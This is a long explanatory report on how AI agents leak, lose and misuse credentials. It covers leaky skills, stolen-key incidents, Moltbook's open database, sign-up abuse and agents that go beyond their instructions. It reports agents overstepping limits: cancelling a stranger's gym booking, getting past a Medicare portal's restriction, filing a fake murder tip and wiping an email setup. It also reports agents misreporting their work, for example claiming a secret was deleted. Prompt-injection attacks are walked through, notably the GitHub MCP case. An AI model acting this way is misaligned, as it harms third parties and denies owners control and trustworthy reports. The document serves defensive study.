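| Memory file | The agent makes a note of how to use the service | Later sessions, including those on unrelated tasks |
| Message to another agent | The agent hands over part of the work | The other agent, which may make all of these copies again |

(The service may keep a copy too, which is how Moltbook came to expose its agents' keys.)

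A person who creates a key in a dashboard can paste it into a settings file, so the model may never see it. An agent that registers by running a command gets the key back in the command's output, and the model reads it before it is saved. If the agent then saves the key with another command, the key enters the conversation a second time. A tool can avoid both exposures by collecting the key itself, as Stripe's command-line program does.

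Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often store keys in them to keep the keys out of the code. But a program normally passes its variables on to every program it starts. If an agent has an email key in its environment and runs an image converter, the converter probably gets the key too.

Deleting one copy leaves the others, so the only sure remedy is to cancel the key.

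### How skills leak credentials

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills expose secrets in these ways. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on skillsmp.com on 12 February 2026.

The researchers first examined only the files. A search for terms such as "token" and for the prefixes of common API keys ruled out about half the sample. They then searched the prose of the remaining skills for credential terms close to verbs such as "send" or "log", and for wording typical of prompt injection. They also checked whether the code passed a credential to a function that transmits, prints or saves data. These checks left 3,156 candidates.

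The researchers then ran each candidate with Claude Code in a sandbox containing fake credentials, which they marked so that they could trace any leak to a particular skill. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction planted in something the agent read, such as a web page telling it to output the API key. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run. They judged 907 harmless, generally because the skill needed to send the credential to do its stated job.

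The other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 security issues. The reviewers attributed the issues to carelessness in 437 of these skills and to malice in 83.

Debug output caused 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, or 73.5%. Typically, a developer adds a line that prints the token to check that the login worked, then forgets to remove it. This does little harm on the developer's own screen, but an agent's model reads whatever a script prints. One skill for Google Workspace (not the malicious one described earlier) printed its access and refresh tokens. Chen and colleagues confirmed that a planted instruction could then extract them.

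An attacker who wants a token from the model's context still has to make the agent repeat it or get hold of the transcript, so the 73.5% measures exposure. The paper also reports that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal execution, which looks too high. By its own breakdown, 237 of the 520 affected skills leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs and reached the reviewers only because of their hostile runs.

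The next largest group, 249 issues in 107 skills, involved credentials written directly into the skill's files, where anyone who downloads the skill can read them. The commit messages for about 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development. Chen and colleagues blame AI coding tools for spreading the habit, but they give no comparable figure for skills without the problem, so the 72% may only reflect how common these tools are among people who write skills.

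Another 110 issues involved secrets in places such as command lines and web addresses, and the last five involved leftover files. One skill for packaging Mac apps wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that every user of the machine could read.

After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where the files contained credentials. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, independent copies of a project that don't pick up later deletions. If a developer removes a key from the original without cancelling it, anyone who finds it in a fork can still use it.

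The 3.1% may well be an underestimate for this registry. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could miss a secret that the code had first copied into another variable. Each sandbox run also stopped after 120 seconds. Rates on other registries may differ.

Chen and colleagues suggest that agent software should remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before the model sees it. This would catch keys with a standard prefix but probably miss many ordinary passwords. It would also interfere with self-registration, because an agent that has just opened an account may need to read its new key from that output.

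### Connectors that still rely on static keys

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to a language model. An MCP server connects the agent to a particular service and usually needs a credential for that service.

*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% required credentials. The analysis found that 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth. These figures count published projects, many of which may have few users, so they don't show what share of agents depend on static keys.

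The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. A thief can test all of them automatically to find the ones that still work.

### How quickly thieves use a stolen key

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes an experiment with fake AWS credentials on decoy web servers. Over six days, a thief used six machines rented from Google Cloud to steal 53 of the credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried to use them to run the cheapest language model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models.

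The thief's script also requested `.claude.json` and `.cursor/mcp.json`, which are settings files for AI coding tools. These files should never be on a public web server, but an agent could easily put them there by publishing its whole working folder.

Amazon saw similar speed on a decoy MCP server, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). The attacker, probably an autonomous agent, took 348 milliseconds to find the tool that handed out fake cloud credentials and tested them within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. A token that expires after an hour would have remained valid throughout, although the thief could not have used it again the next day.

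### The Nx packages

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with millions of weekly downloads, to the npm package registry. The malware searched common file locations and environment variables on each developer's machine for tokens, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, the malware also started any AI command-line tool it found on the victim's machine, with permission checks turned off, and prompted it to search the files. GitGuardian (2025) found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list, and that some of the AI tools refused because the request looked like credential theft. Wiz, however, reports success in "hundreds of cases". The two companies may have counted different machines or defined success differently. The refusals couldn't have protected the victims completely, because the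 malware also searched on its own.

The malware uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories, where anyone could take it. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct credentials from 1,079 machines, and about half still worked when it checked. GitHub quickly deleted most of the repositories, but that didn't cancel the credentials in them.

On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. This second round exposed about ten times as many valid credentials as the first because people had stored secrets in repositories they expected to stay private.

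### The key stolen from METR

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an account of its own loss. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, with a web dashboard to control them. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in its largely AI-written code silently turned the login off and left the dashboard open to the internet for several days.

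The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent revealed it. Anyone who opened the dashboard could give the agent orders as if they were its owner, so the attacker didn't need hidden text. The attacker also set up lasting access to the server and, over three weeks, used the key for model requests worth about $600,000.

METR didn't notice sooner because it often runs very large experiments and was used to odd error messages about usage limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits, so it got no alarming bill. At the time, METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can and shortened the life of its credentials.

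A stolen API key can leave a small company with a large bill. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports on three developers in Mexico whose Google key was allegedly stolen in February. Whoever had it ran up about $82,000 in charges in two days. The developers say Google hadn't offered to reduce the bill.

If METR had used a credential vault, which keeps tokens away from the model, its agent would have had no key to reveal. The attacker could still have used the open dashboard to give the agents work at METR's expense, but METR could then have stopped the spending by shutting down one server.

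### Agents that stole keys to pay for more theft

In November 2026, CJ Moses of Amazon described attacks by agents running on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool. Between 3 October and 5 November, the agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy servers, some of which posed as services for accessing language models. Those requests included the agents' working memory, which contained records of their campaigns. Like many of their victims, the attackers had sent whatever was in the model's context to a server they had no reason to trust.

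Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains how the most prominent campaign paid for itself. The agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their API keys and checked whether the keys worked. They added working keys to a shared pool and used it to pay for the model requests they needed to find more keys. The operators also had the agents grade each credential by what it could access.

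Attackers particularly targeted AI gateways, which are programs such as LiteLLM that pass an organisation's requests to several model providers. One gateway may hold keys for all of them. Microsoft (2026) had warned in August that attackers were treating such systems as control points, where they might also find database credentials.

The agents' records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon couldn't verify every outcome, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. An agent's report of a successful break-in isn't strong evidence, so the number of real victims is uncertain. There is much stronger evidence that the agents were stealing and reusing keys.

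Stolen keys also sell for more than they used to. Google found that the average advertised price of an AI-related account more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Google also found a server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets and a dashboard for checking them.

A service can make a stolen token less useful by accepting it only from certain internet addresses and limiting the rate of requests. Columbus Post describes a case, investigated by Cloudflare, in which attackers used an account-level token with neither restriction to try to copy databases about 400 times within an hour. An address restriction might not have helped in a separate campaign, investigated by Google, because the attacker worked from inside the victim's own cloud account.

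### Misusing a token without taking it

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, shows how an attacker can benefit from a token without seeing it. The company demonstrated the attack on repositories it had set up itself. The imaginary victim had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server, using one token that covered all of the repositories.

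On GitHub, anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an issue. The attacker opened one complaining that the game's author wasn't widely recognised. As a fix, the attacker asked for someone to read the introductory files in all of the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author to the game's introductory file.

The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, to look at the open issues. The agent read the request, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a proposed change to the public game. Anyone could read the names of the user's private projects, their salary and their plan to move to South America.

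GitHub received only valid requests from the user's own agent, each for something the token allowed. A shorter-lived token wouldn't have helped, because it would still have had to work while the agent was doing its job. GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the MCP server either, because the server had worked as designed. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each use of a tool, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

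In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the attack to a combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The agent had all three through a single connector. The user's request needed only the Pacman repository, and a token limited to that repository would have blocked access to the private data.

Invariant Labs considers fixed token permissions too rigid for many agents. It recommends a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, enforced by software outside the model, and it sells software that enforces such rules. The rule would have blocked this attack, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories, such as updating a library and the program that uses it. For an agent that always works on the same project, a token limited to that project is simpler.

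An attacker can also trick an agent into handing over the token. In a 2026 case listed in *Agent Authenticator*, an attacker put instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Coding agents that ran automatically on the project's build system followed them and leaked the project's secrets through the code-hosting site. *Agent Authenticator* proposes tying credentials to secure hardware so that a leaked copy won't work elsewhere, but notes that an attacker who controls what the agent reads could still misuse any service the agent has permission to use.

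Temporary credentials can be dangerous too if they permit too much. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that a single prompt could make an agent hosted on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore reveal its temporary cloud credentials, according to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*. The default permissions were so broad that these credentials also gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations. An attacker could also have taken any API key that a user had pasted into those conversations. Amazon had blocked this way of getting the credentials by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September.

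## Exposed token stores and mass sign-ups: the risks to the service

Thieves who search laptops and public repositories collect tokens a few at a time, but a service may keep every token it has issued in one database. On 31 January 2026, anyone who knew where to look could read Moltbook's database.

### An open database

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases and lets web pages query them directly. A page needs a key that identifies the project, and Supabase intends this key to be public. Wiz found Moltbook's key within minutes in the JavaScript that the site sent to every visitor.

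A public key is safe only if the database also has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. For example, a rule might let an agent read only its own messages. Moltbook had no such rules, so its public key worked much like an administrator's password.

Moltbook left about 4.75 million records exposed. They included the API keys of 1.5 million agents, the claim tokens for their accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of those conversations, agents had shared keys for other services, including OpenAI's. Moltbook could reset its own keys, but it couldn't cancel the keys for other services.

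Most of the email addresses (29,631) came from a sign-up list for a planned developer product. That leaves only about 5,400 for the 17,000 owners, so most owners probably joined with just an X account.

Jameson O'Reilly, another security researcher, found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public. Moltbook closed the holes in several steps over about three hours, according to the timeline that Wiz published:

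| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the open table of agents |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that it can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the developer sign-up list |
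| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

Anyone could therefore still edit posts for 75 minutes after the first fix.

### Why write access was worse

A stolen key lets an attacker publish as one agent, but a new post has no readers yet. An attacker with write access could change an already popular post under its author's name, without needing that agent's key. Wiz confirmed this by changing the title and text of a live post.

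Roytburg (2026) points out in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that many of the readers were OpenClaw agents with access to their owners' files and passwords. An instruction planted in a post could therefore do harm far outside Moltbook. Tran (2026) adds in *Lessons from Moltbook* that agents on such a forum read each other's output, so a single injection can spread from agent to agent. An assessment of the first 72 hours flagged 506 prompt injections. An attacker with write access could have put the same kind of text into the most-read posts.

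In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly described a subtler attack. Agents read their own earlier posts, so an attacker could plant instructions there, which an agent might trust more than a stranger's. This is a plausible prediction.

Altered posts are also harder to clean up than leaked keys. Moltbook could invalidate every stolen key with one reset, but planted text would stay on the site until somebody found it, and Moltbook would have needed a clean copy to compare against. Wiz concluded that the exposure cast doubt on all posts, votes and reputation scores from the period.

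### Careless settings and weak design

The missing access rules were an ordinary configuration mistake that could also have happened on a forum for people. Wiz traced the problem to a single Supabase setting. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of Moltbook's code, and Wiz has found similar mistakes in other applications built that way.

Storing the keys in readable form was a separate mistake. Abba Baba, a marketplace where agents offer services, stores only a hash of each API key. When an agent presents its key, the service hashes it and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who reads the table gets values that don't work as keys. Hashing would have protected Moltbook's agents against someone who could only read the database. An attacker with write access to the table could still have replaced a stored hash with the hash of a key they had chosen.

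The sign-up process also put agents at risk. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that owners had verified only a little over 16,000 agents. The other 1.47 million or so still had claim tokens in the database, so an attacker could have claimed them first. Far fewer tokens would have been available if they had expired after a day.

Recovery was also difficult because an agent could register without contact details, leaving Moltbook no way to send it a new key. O'Reilly warned that a reset would lock the agents out, and assumed that Moltbook hadn't done one. Moltbook did reset the keys, and Li reports that 75.4% of the agents that had seemed to run by themselves disappeared from the two-week study. Some owners may have lost interest, but an unattended agent also has nobody to notice that its key has stopped working.

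A service can avoid this by asking for a contact address at registration, or by having each agent hold its own private key. Abba Baba uses the second method at sign-up, when the agent signs a short message with the key to its cryptocurrency wallet. After a leak, such an agent could in principle sign another message and receive a new API key without its owner's help.

### What the 88-to-1 ratio means

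Wiz's figure of 88 agents per owner probably overstates how many agents a typical owner ran. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who investigated the database, had registered 500,000 of the accounts himself using a single agent. Without those accounts, the ratio falls to about 59.

Even the figure of 59 agents per owner is misleading, because most of the accounts had no verified owner. If the 17,000 owners verified about 16,000 agents, a typical owner had roughly one. Nobody knows how many people opened the unverified accounts.

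The ratio is better evidence of how easy registration was. Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes. There was no rate limit, so he could do this with a loop.

Most of these accounts did nothing visible. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000 agents, some 12% of those registered, posted or commented during its study. This supports treating the headline total as close to meaningless. An idle account takes up little more than a row in a service's database, but its owner can put it to use later.

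### What people did with the accounts

The clearest abuse came from very few accounts. *When Agents Talk* identified two apparent spam campaigns on 31 January, involving accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The campaigns produced 7,179 posts containing hostility, manipulation or deceptive requests for engagement. Li found that four accounts had written 32.1% of all comments, coordinating their timing to less than a second. Their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened. Capping activity per account would have stopped both cases, unlike capping sign-ups.

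Far more accounts took part in minting cryptocurrency tokens. Outside developers had invented a scheme in which an agent claimed tokens by publishing a post like this one:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

A separate website read the minting posts and credited the tokens. Ayan (2026, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*) collected 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first two months and found that 62.8% were minting posts or similar transactions. Of the agents that posted, 109,959 (63.7%) posted only these.

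Activity peaked on 9 February, when 73,750 agents posted for the first time and 96% of the day's 371,221 posts were transactions. The day before, Moltbook had begun limiting accounts to three posts on their first day. The timing may be a coincidence, but because each post earns tokens, the obvious response to such a limit is to open more accounts.

Whether minting counts as abuse is debatable, since the agents did it openly and Moltbook hadn't built its forum for any one kind of post. But it made conversations harder to find. Only 8.2% of the transaction posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of the others.

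### Why a CAPTCHA can't be the gate

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A service that welcomes agents can't put one on its sign-up page without turning away the customers it wants. A CAPTCHA wouldn't keep out a determined attacker either. Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents, lists CAPTCHA solving among its features. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research that put the price of having people solve CAPTCHAs as low as $1 per thousand.

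Services have tried several substitutes. Moltiversity, a training site for OpenClaw agents, combines a computational puzzle, a limit per internet address and privileges that agents have to earn. Abba Baba requires a wallet containing at least $1. Here is roughly what these and some other checks would cost:

| Check | Cost to an honest agent | Cost of 10,000 accounts to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
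| Five accounts per internet address per day | A wait, if other agents share the address | 2,000 addresses for a day, or 100 for 20 days |
| Proof of work taking two seconds | Two seconds | Under six hours on one processor core |
| $1 wallet balance, checked once | A wallet with $1 in it | $1 plus transfer fees |
| $1 fee | $1 and a way to pay it | $10,000 |
| Statement from an agent provider | An account with a provider the service trusts | 10,000 accounts with trusted providers, bought, opened or stolen |
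| Privileges earned through quizzes | A few minutes and some model use | The same for each account, but many can run at once |

Limits on sign-ups per IP address are easy to add and would have stopped a simple loop like Nagli's, but an attacker can rent more addresses. Browserbase offers to route traffic through home internet connections, which a service can't easily block without also blocking ordinary users. Legitimate agents often run in large data centres and may share an address with strangers, who could use up the day's five sign-ups before those agents try to register.

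Moltiversity's proof of work requires the agent to find a number that produces a hash starting with 20 zero bits. This takes about a million attempts on average, or one to three seconds. Unlike the steps in Cloudflare's puzzle, the attempts don't depend on each other, so an attacker can divide them among many processors or run them on a graphics card. Making the puzzle 100 times harder would increase the processor time an attacker needs to a few weeks, but an agent on a small computer would then need several minutes to solve it.

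An attacker can use the same dollar to register many identities with Abba Baba. The service checks each wallet's balance only at registration and takes nothing, so the attacker can register one wallet, send the dollar to the next and repeat. Abba Baba calculates that at $1 per wallet, farming 10,000 identities costs $10,000, but that would be true only if each wallet had to keep its dollar. The check also currently runs on a test network, where the coins aren't real money, and Abba Baba's announcement describes agents collecting them from a faucet, a site that gives them away.

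A fee or a locked deposit would require someone to actually commit the $10,000. It would also bring back a human step in most cases, since somebody has to put money in the agent's wallet. That may be acceptable for a paid service, but a free forum would probably lose many of its members.

With an identity assertion, the service relies on somebody else's checks. In auth.md's ID-JAG, for example, the provider vouches for a particular user. Another example is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing web requests. AWS supports it in a browser it hosts for agents, which signs every request with a private key. A website can then verify where the request came from and, if the agent misbehaves, block the agent or complain to AWS. An attacker would have to open many accounts with a trusted provider or compromise one. But an honest user's agent may have no provider to vouch for it if it runs on the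 user's own computer, as OpenClaw agents typically do.

Delaying privileges can make mass sign-ups less useful, though it doesn't prevent them. On Moltiversity, a new agent can take courses and quizzes but needs 15 points to publish notes. According to the site's points table, an agent can earn that many by passing the same quiz twice, with a five-minute wait between attempts. New agents can also vote immediately, a privilege that someone with thousands of accounts would want.

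A service should instead withhold from new accounts whatever becomes valuable in bulk, such as votes, outgoing messages or free computing time. Abba Baba starts every agent with a trust score of zero and raises it as the agent completes transactions. A transaction record is harder to fake than a quiz result, although an attacker with two accounts could trade between them.

### Telling a model from a script

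A service can also try to admit agents and keep out ordinary scripts. Browser Use, another company that provides browsers for agents, let an agent open a free account and get an API key by solving a maths problem, without a person opening the dashboard. Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot* reproduces one of these problems, about two trains and a bird, written in scrambled text like Moltbook's. By August 2026 the company had retired the experiment and was telling most users to create a key themselves and give it to their agent.

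The reading test that Xu and Li published in October is more systematic. They define Proof-of-Agentness as a way to verify that a language model takes part in an interaction, whether by interpreting information, choosing an action or producing a response. They argue that solving a CAPTCHA takes a person's attention and running a model uses an agent's tokens, but a script can repeat a request almost for free.

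To create a challenge, the service draws a set of invented facts, inserts them into a prepared report and asks a question about them. Because it holds the facts as data, it can calculate the answer without a model. One example is a 624-word report on laboratory tests of six substances, which includes irrelevant numbers and an early conclusion that the text later withdraws. The question is which of two receptors had the higher value on a particular measurement.

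The eight models scored between 85% and 100% on a set of 100 questions. Answers averaged 1,647 tokens, and the median time ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds across models. The service needed only about a third of a millisecond to create a challenge and check the answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost four points, two of them because a safety filter stopped it from answering questions about food safety.

One of the two scripts scored 21%, which is rather high for a gate. With unlimited retries, it would get in after about five attempts, and it needed only about three milliseconds per question. A service could require three correct answers in a row. If each answer is independent, this script would pass less than 1% of the time, but about one in ten honest agents would also fail.

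The challenges also depend on secrecy. They all came from a library of 40 report templates and 291 questions, and someone who collected enough examples could write a script to answer them. Xu and Li recommend replacing the library regularly, but an attacker could presumably have a language model rewrite the script just as often.

Nagli used an agent to register his 500,000 accounts, so the agent could have answered the questions itself. At 1,647 tokens per account, that would have taken about 820 million tokens. If a small model costs 50 cents per million tokens, the bill would be around $400, which is enough to discourage a prank but not a profitable fraud.

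The other half of the study looked at behaviour, using 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, six bot set-ups and three agent set-ups. Xu and Li trained four classifiers on 40 signals, such as window size, clicks, scrolling and timing, and tested them on shopping tasks left out of the training data. Average accuracy was 95.8%, and the best classifier made no mistakes in 600 visits. Every error was a bot mistaken for an agent or an agent mistaken for a bot. In the worst case, a classifier mistook 47 of 360 bot visits for agent visits, the kind of error that would let a spammer in.

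These results come from one shop and only a few agents, so they may not hold elsewhere. They also help less with self-registration than with shopping, because an agent that signs up from a command line doesn't click or scroll. A service would have little to measure except the timing and form of the agent's requests.

### Agents that hire people

Some services will still require a human step, such as confirming a phone number, but an agent can now pay somebody to do it. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, is a marketplace where agents can post jobs for people through an API and hold the payment in escrow. Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 job listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through the API or an MCP connection, and the rest through the website.

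Eight listings sought accounts in bulk or for other suspicious purposes. Some offered workers $12–15 to create a Gmail account and register it with Google Voice, a phone service. These listings had up to 100 places each, and one attracted 87 applications. Another listing offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and a $60 job asked for help with one-time login codes.

Mehta and Deshkumar describe the account-creation jobs as the work of human operators who used the site to automate fraud. The study doesn't show that agents came up with these jobs, since a person can use an API key too. Mehta and Deshkumar found it harder to establish that agents were acting by themselves. Some accounts posted jobs from templates less than a minute apart, which suggests automation, but a person could still have been behind them.

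It is also unclear how many accounts anyone bought. The paper's figures for filled jobs conflict, but even the higher one is only about 2% of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the researchers applied for a harmless job, following an Instagram page, and completed it as part of the application. The employer never accepted the application, and no payment arrived. The $12–15 is therefore only an advertised price, and some employers may have set it without intending to pay.

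The marketplace could screen out the crudest listings fairly easily. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as searching for phrases about creating accounts, and applied them to all 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, only one of which was harmless. However, the researchers had read the same listings before writing the rules, and a fraudster could reword a job to avoid being flagged.

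At the advertised price, 10,000 phone-verified accounts would cost $120,000–150,000, far more than with any check in the earlier table whose price is known. A phone check can therefore protect a forum or a free trial, where an account is worth only a few cents to a spammer. It offers much less protection to a service that gives each new customer $50 of free computing.

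## Agents that exceed their instructions, and what per-action approval prevents

An agent can also do harm when its token hasn't been stolen and its owner opened the account honestly. It may misunderstand what the owner wants or do more than the owner would have allowed, and the service accepts the request because it looks like any other.

### A stranger's place on a waiting list

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* retells an ABC Australia story about Andrew, who works for an AI company in Australia and had OpenClaw book his gym classes because he found it a chore. The agent first offered to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether there was a way to move up the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and told Andrew that he had moved from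 fourth to third.

When Andrew asked it to undo this, the agent said it couldn't and that the other person would have to join the list again. Andrew then had it write to the software company about the flaw it had used.

Andrew had only asked whether something was possible. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent described the cancellation as a test of whether the booking system checked who was cancelling. Security testers look for the same flaw, but they normally use a second account of their own.

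The software company shares the blame, because its system let one customer cancel another's reservation. The security company Aikido recreated the situation on a dummy booking site with the same flaws, and ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) summarises the results. Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, got round the site's seven-day booking limit in nine of ten runs. In two runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but what Andrew's agent did was not an isolated case.

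### Test agents on government websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed incidents it had found in transcripts of its own tests. In one, it had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, to carry out example tasks on random web pages. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the agent came across a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". A spam filter caught the message, so no detective spent time on it.

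The agent's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most people would have understood that inventing a witness in a murder case was not allowed. Anthropic thinks the model was just producing sample text for the task.

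Anthropic's test agents also submitted 20 applications for US visas. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026. All 20 were incomplete and the State Department processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

*Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) describes two mistakes that suggest how agents come to exceed their instructions. In one test, a practice copy of a government form failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted it. Anthropic hasn't said which agency received it, so it may not have been a visa form. In the other test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final confirmation, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more screen. An instruction like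 this works only if the agent can recognise the last step.

Anthropic sees a common pattern in which a model may look for a workaround when a task turns out to be impossible or a tool fails, instead of reporting the problem. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 needed data that a state agency normally charges for. It requested an access token through a public part of the agency's website and used it to get the data for free.

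An OpenAI agent had gone further on 18 June, during OpenAI's test of how well it could research public spending on medicines. An Australian government portal for Medicare statistics denied it some information, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got round the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but that the portal held no individual patients' data. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

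The gym's server accepted everything Andrew's agent sent, but the Medicare portal refused. A refusal is an obvious moment for an agent to stop and ask a person, and software outside the model could enforce that pause. It is hard to say whether a person would have stopped this breach, because neither OpenAI nor the government has published the technical details.

Reading transcripts afterwards is a slow substitute for approving each action. OpenAI found the Medicare breach after 54 days and told the Australian government after 84 days. Anthropic found the murder tip after 72 days, and 19 of the visa applications more than a year after its agents submitted them.

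### Two weeks with loosely controlled agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents a lot of freedom to see what would go wrong. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. The agents could run any shell command and rewrite their own instruction files. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers chatted with them and tried to break them.

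Most of the researchers' attempts were adversarial, but many involved no technical trick. In one case, a researcher told a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and later asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it eventually suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation. The researcher agreed twice. Ash then wiped the setup and said the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

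Ash asked for approval before an irreversible step, but it asked the researcher, who had nothing to lose, instead of the owner, who had to reinstall everything. An approval request therefore has to reach the owner through a channel where no one else can answer it.

Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, then disclosed it when a researcher asked for the email's full text. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and the contents of nine of them, after the stranger claimed to be in a hurry.

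In a less hostile test, a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch for changes. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Two agents asked to respond to each other's messages kept talking for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost only 60 cents, but the owner hadn't asked for the conversation.

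Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, so their study can't show how often an ordinary owner would run into them. The agents resisted some attacks, including a request to help fake an email's sender. They also acted on their own less than the researchers had expected, often asking for detailed instructions even after their owners had told them to work alone.

### Safety rules that agents break in ordinary use

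Some skills contain their own approval rules, such as an instruction to confirm with the user before unlocking a door. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched for requests from well-meaning users that would make an agent break such rules. From 13,433 skills on ClawHub, they kept 402 that stated explicit safety rules, could change something and handled sensitive data. A language model wrote requests and kept revising them to get closer to a violation. An OpenClaw agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in a sandbox.

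The agent broke at least one rule in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%). This is not an everyday failure rate, because the researchers tried up to 50 requests per skill, ran each three times and counted the worst of the three runs. Some requests were also pushy, such as "Fire alarm! Delete Draft v2 NOW!"

The door-lock rule failed for two reasons. The skill's script waited for a typed answer, which the agent could not give, and treated the missing answer as a yes. The skill also offered a second command that operated the lock without any check, and the agent used that one. The user in this test wanted the door open, so no harm resulted, but the door would also have opened if the agent had misunderstood the request.

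Another skill required a "yes" from the user before sending an email. The agent showed a summary and asked for approval. The simulated user replied "I'm not going to generate that content", and the agent sent the email without a "yes", reasoning that the user had agreed by supplying the text earlier. A language model played the user, and the reply sounds more like a model declining a task than a customer changing their mind.

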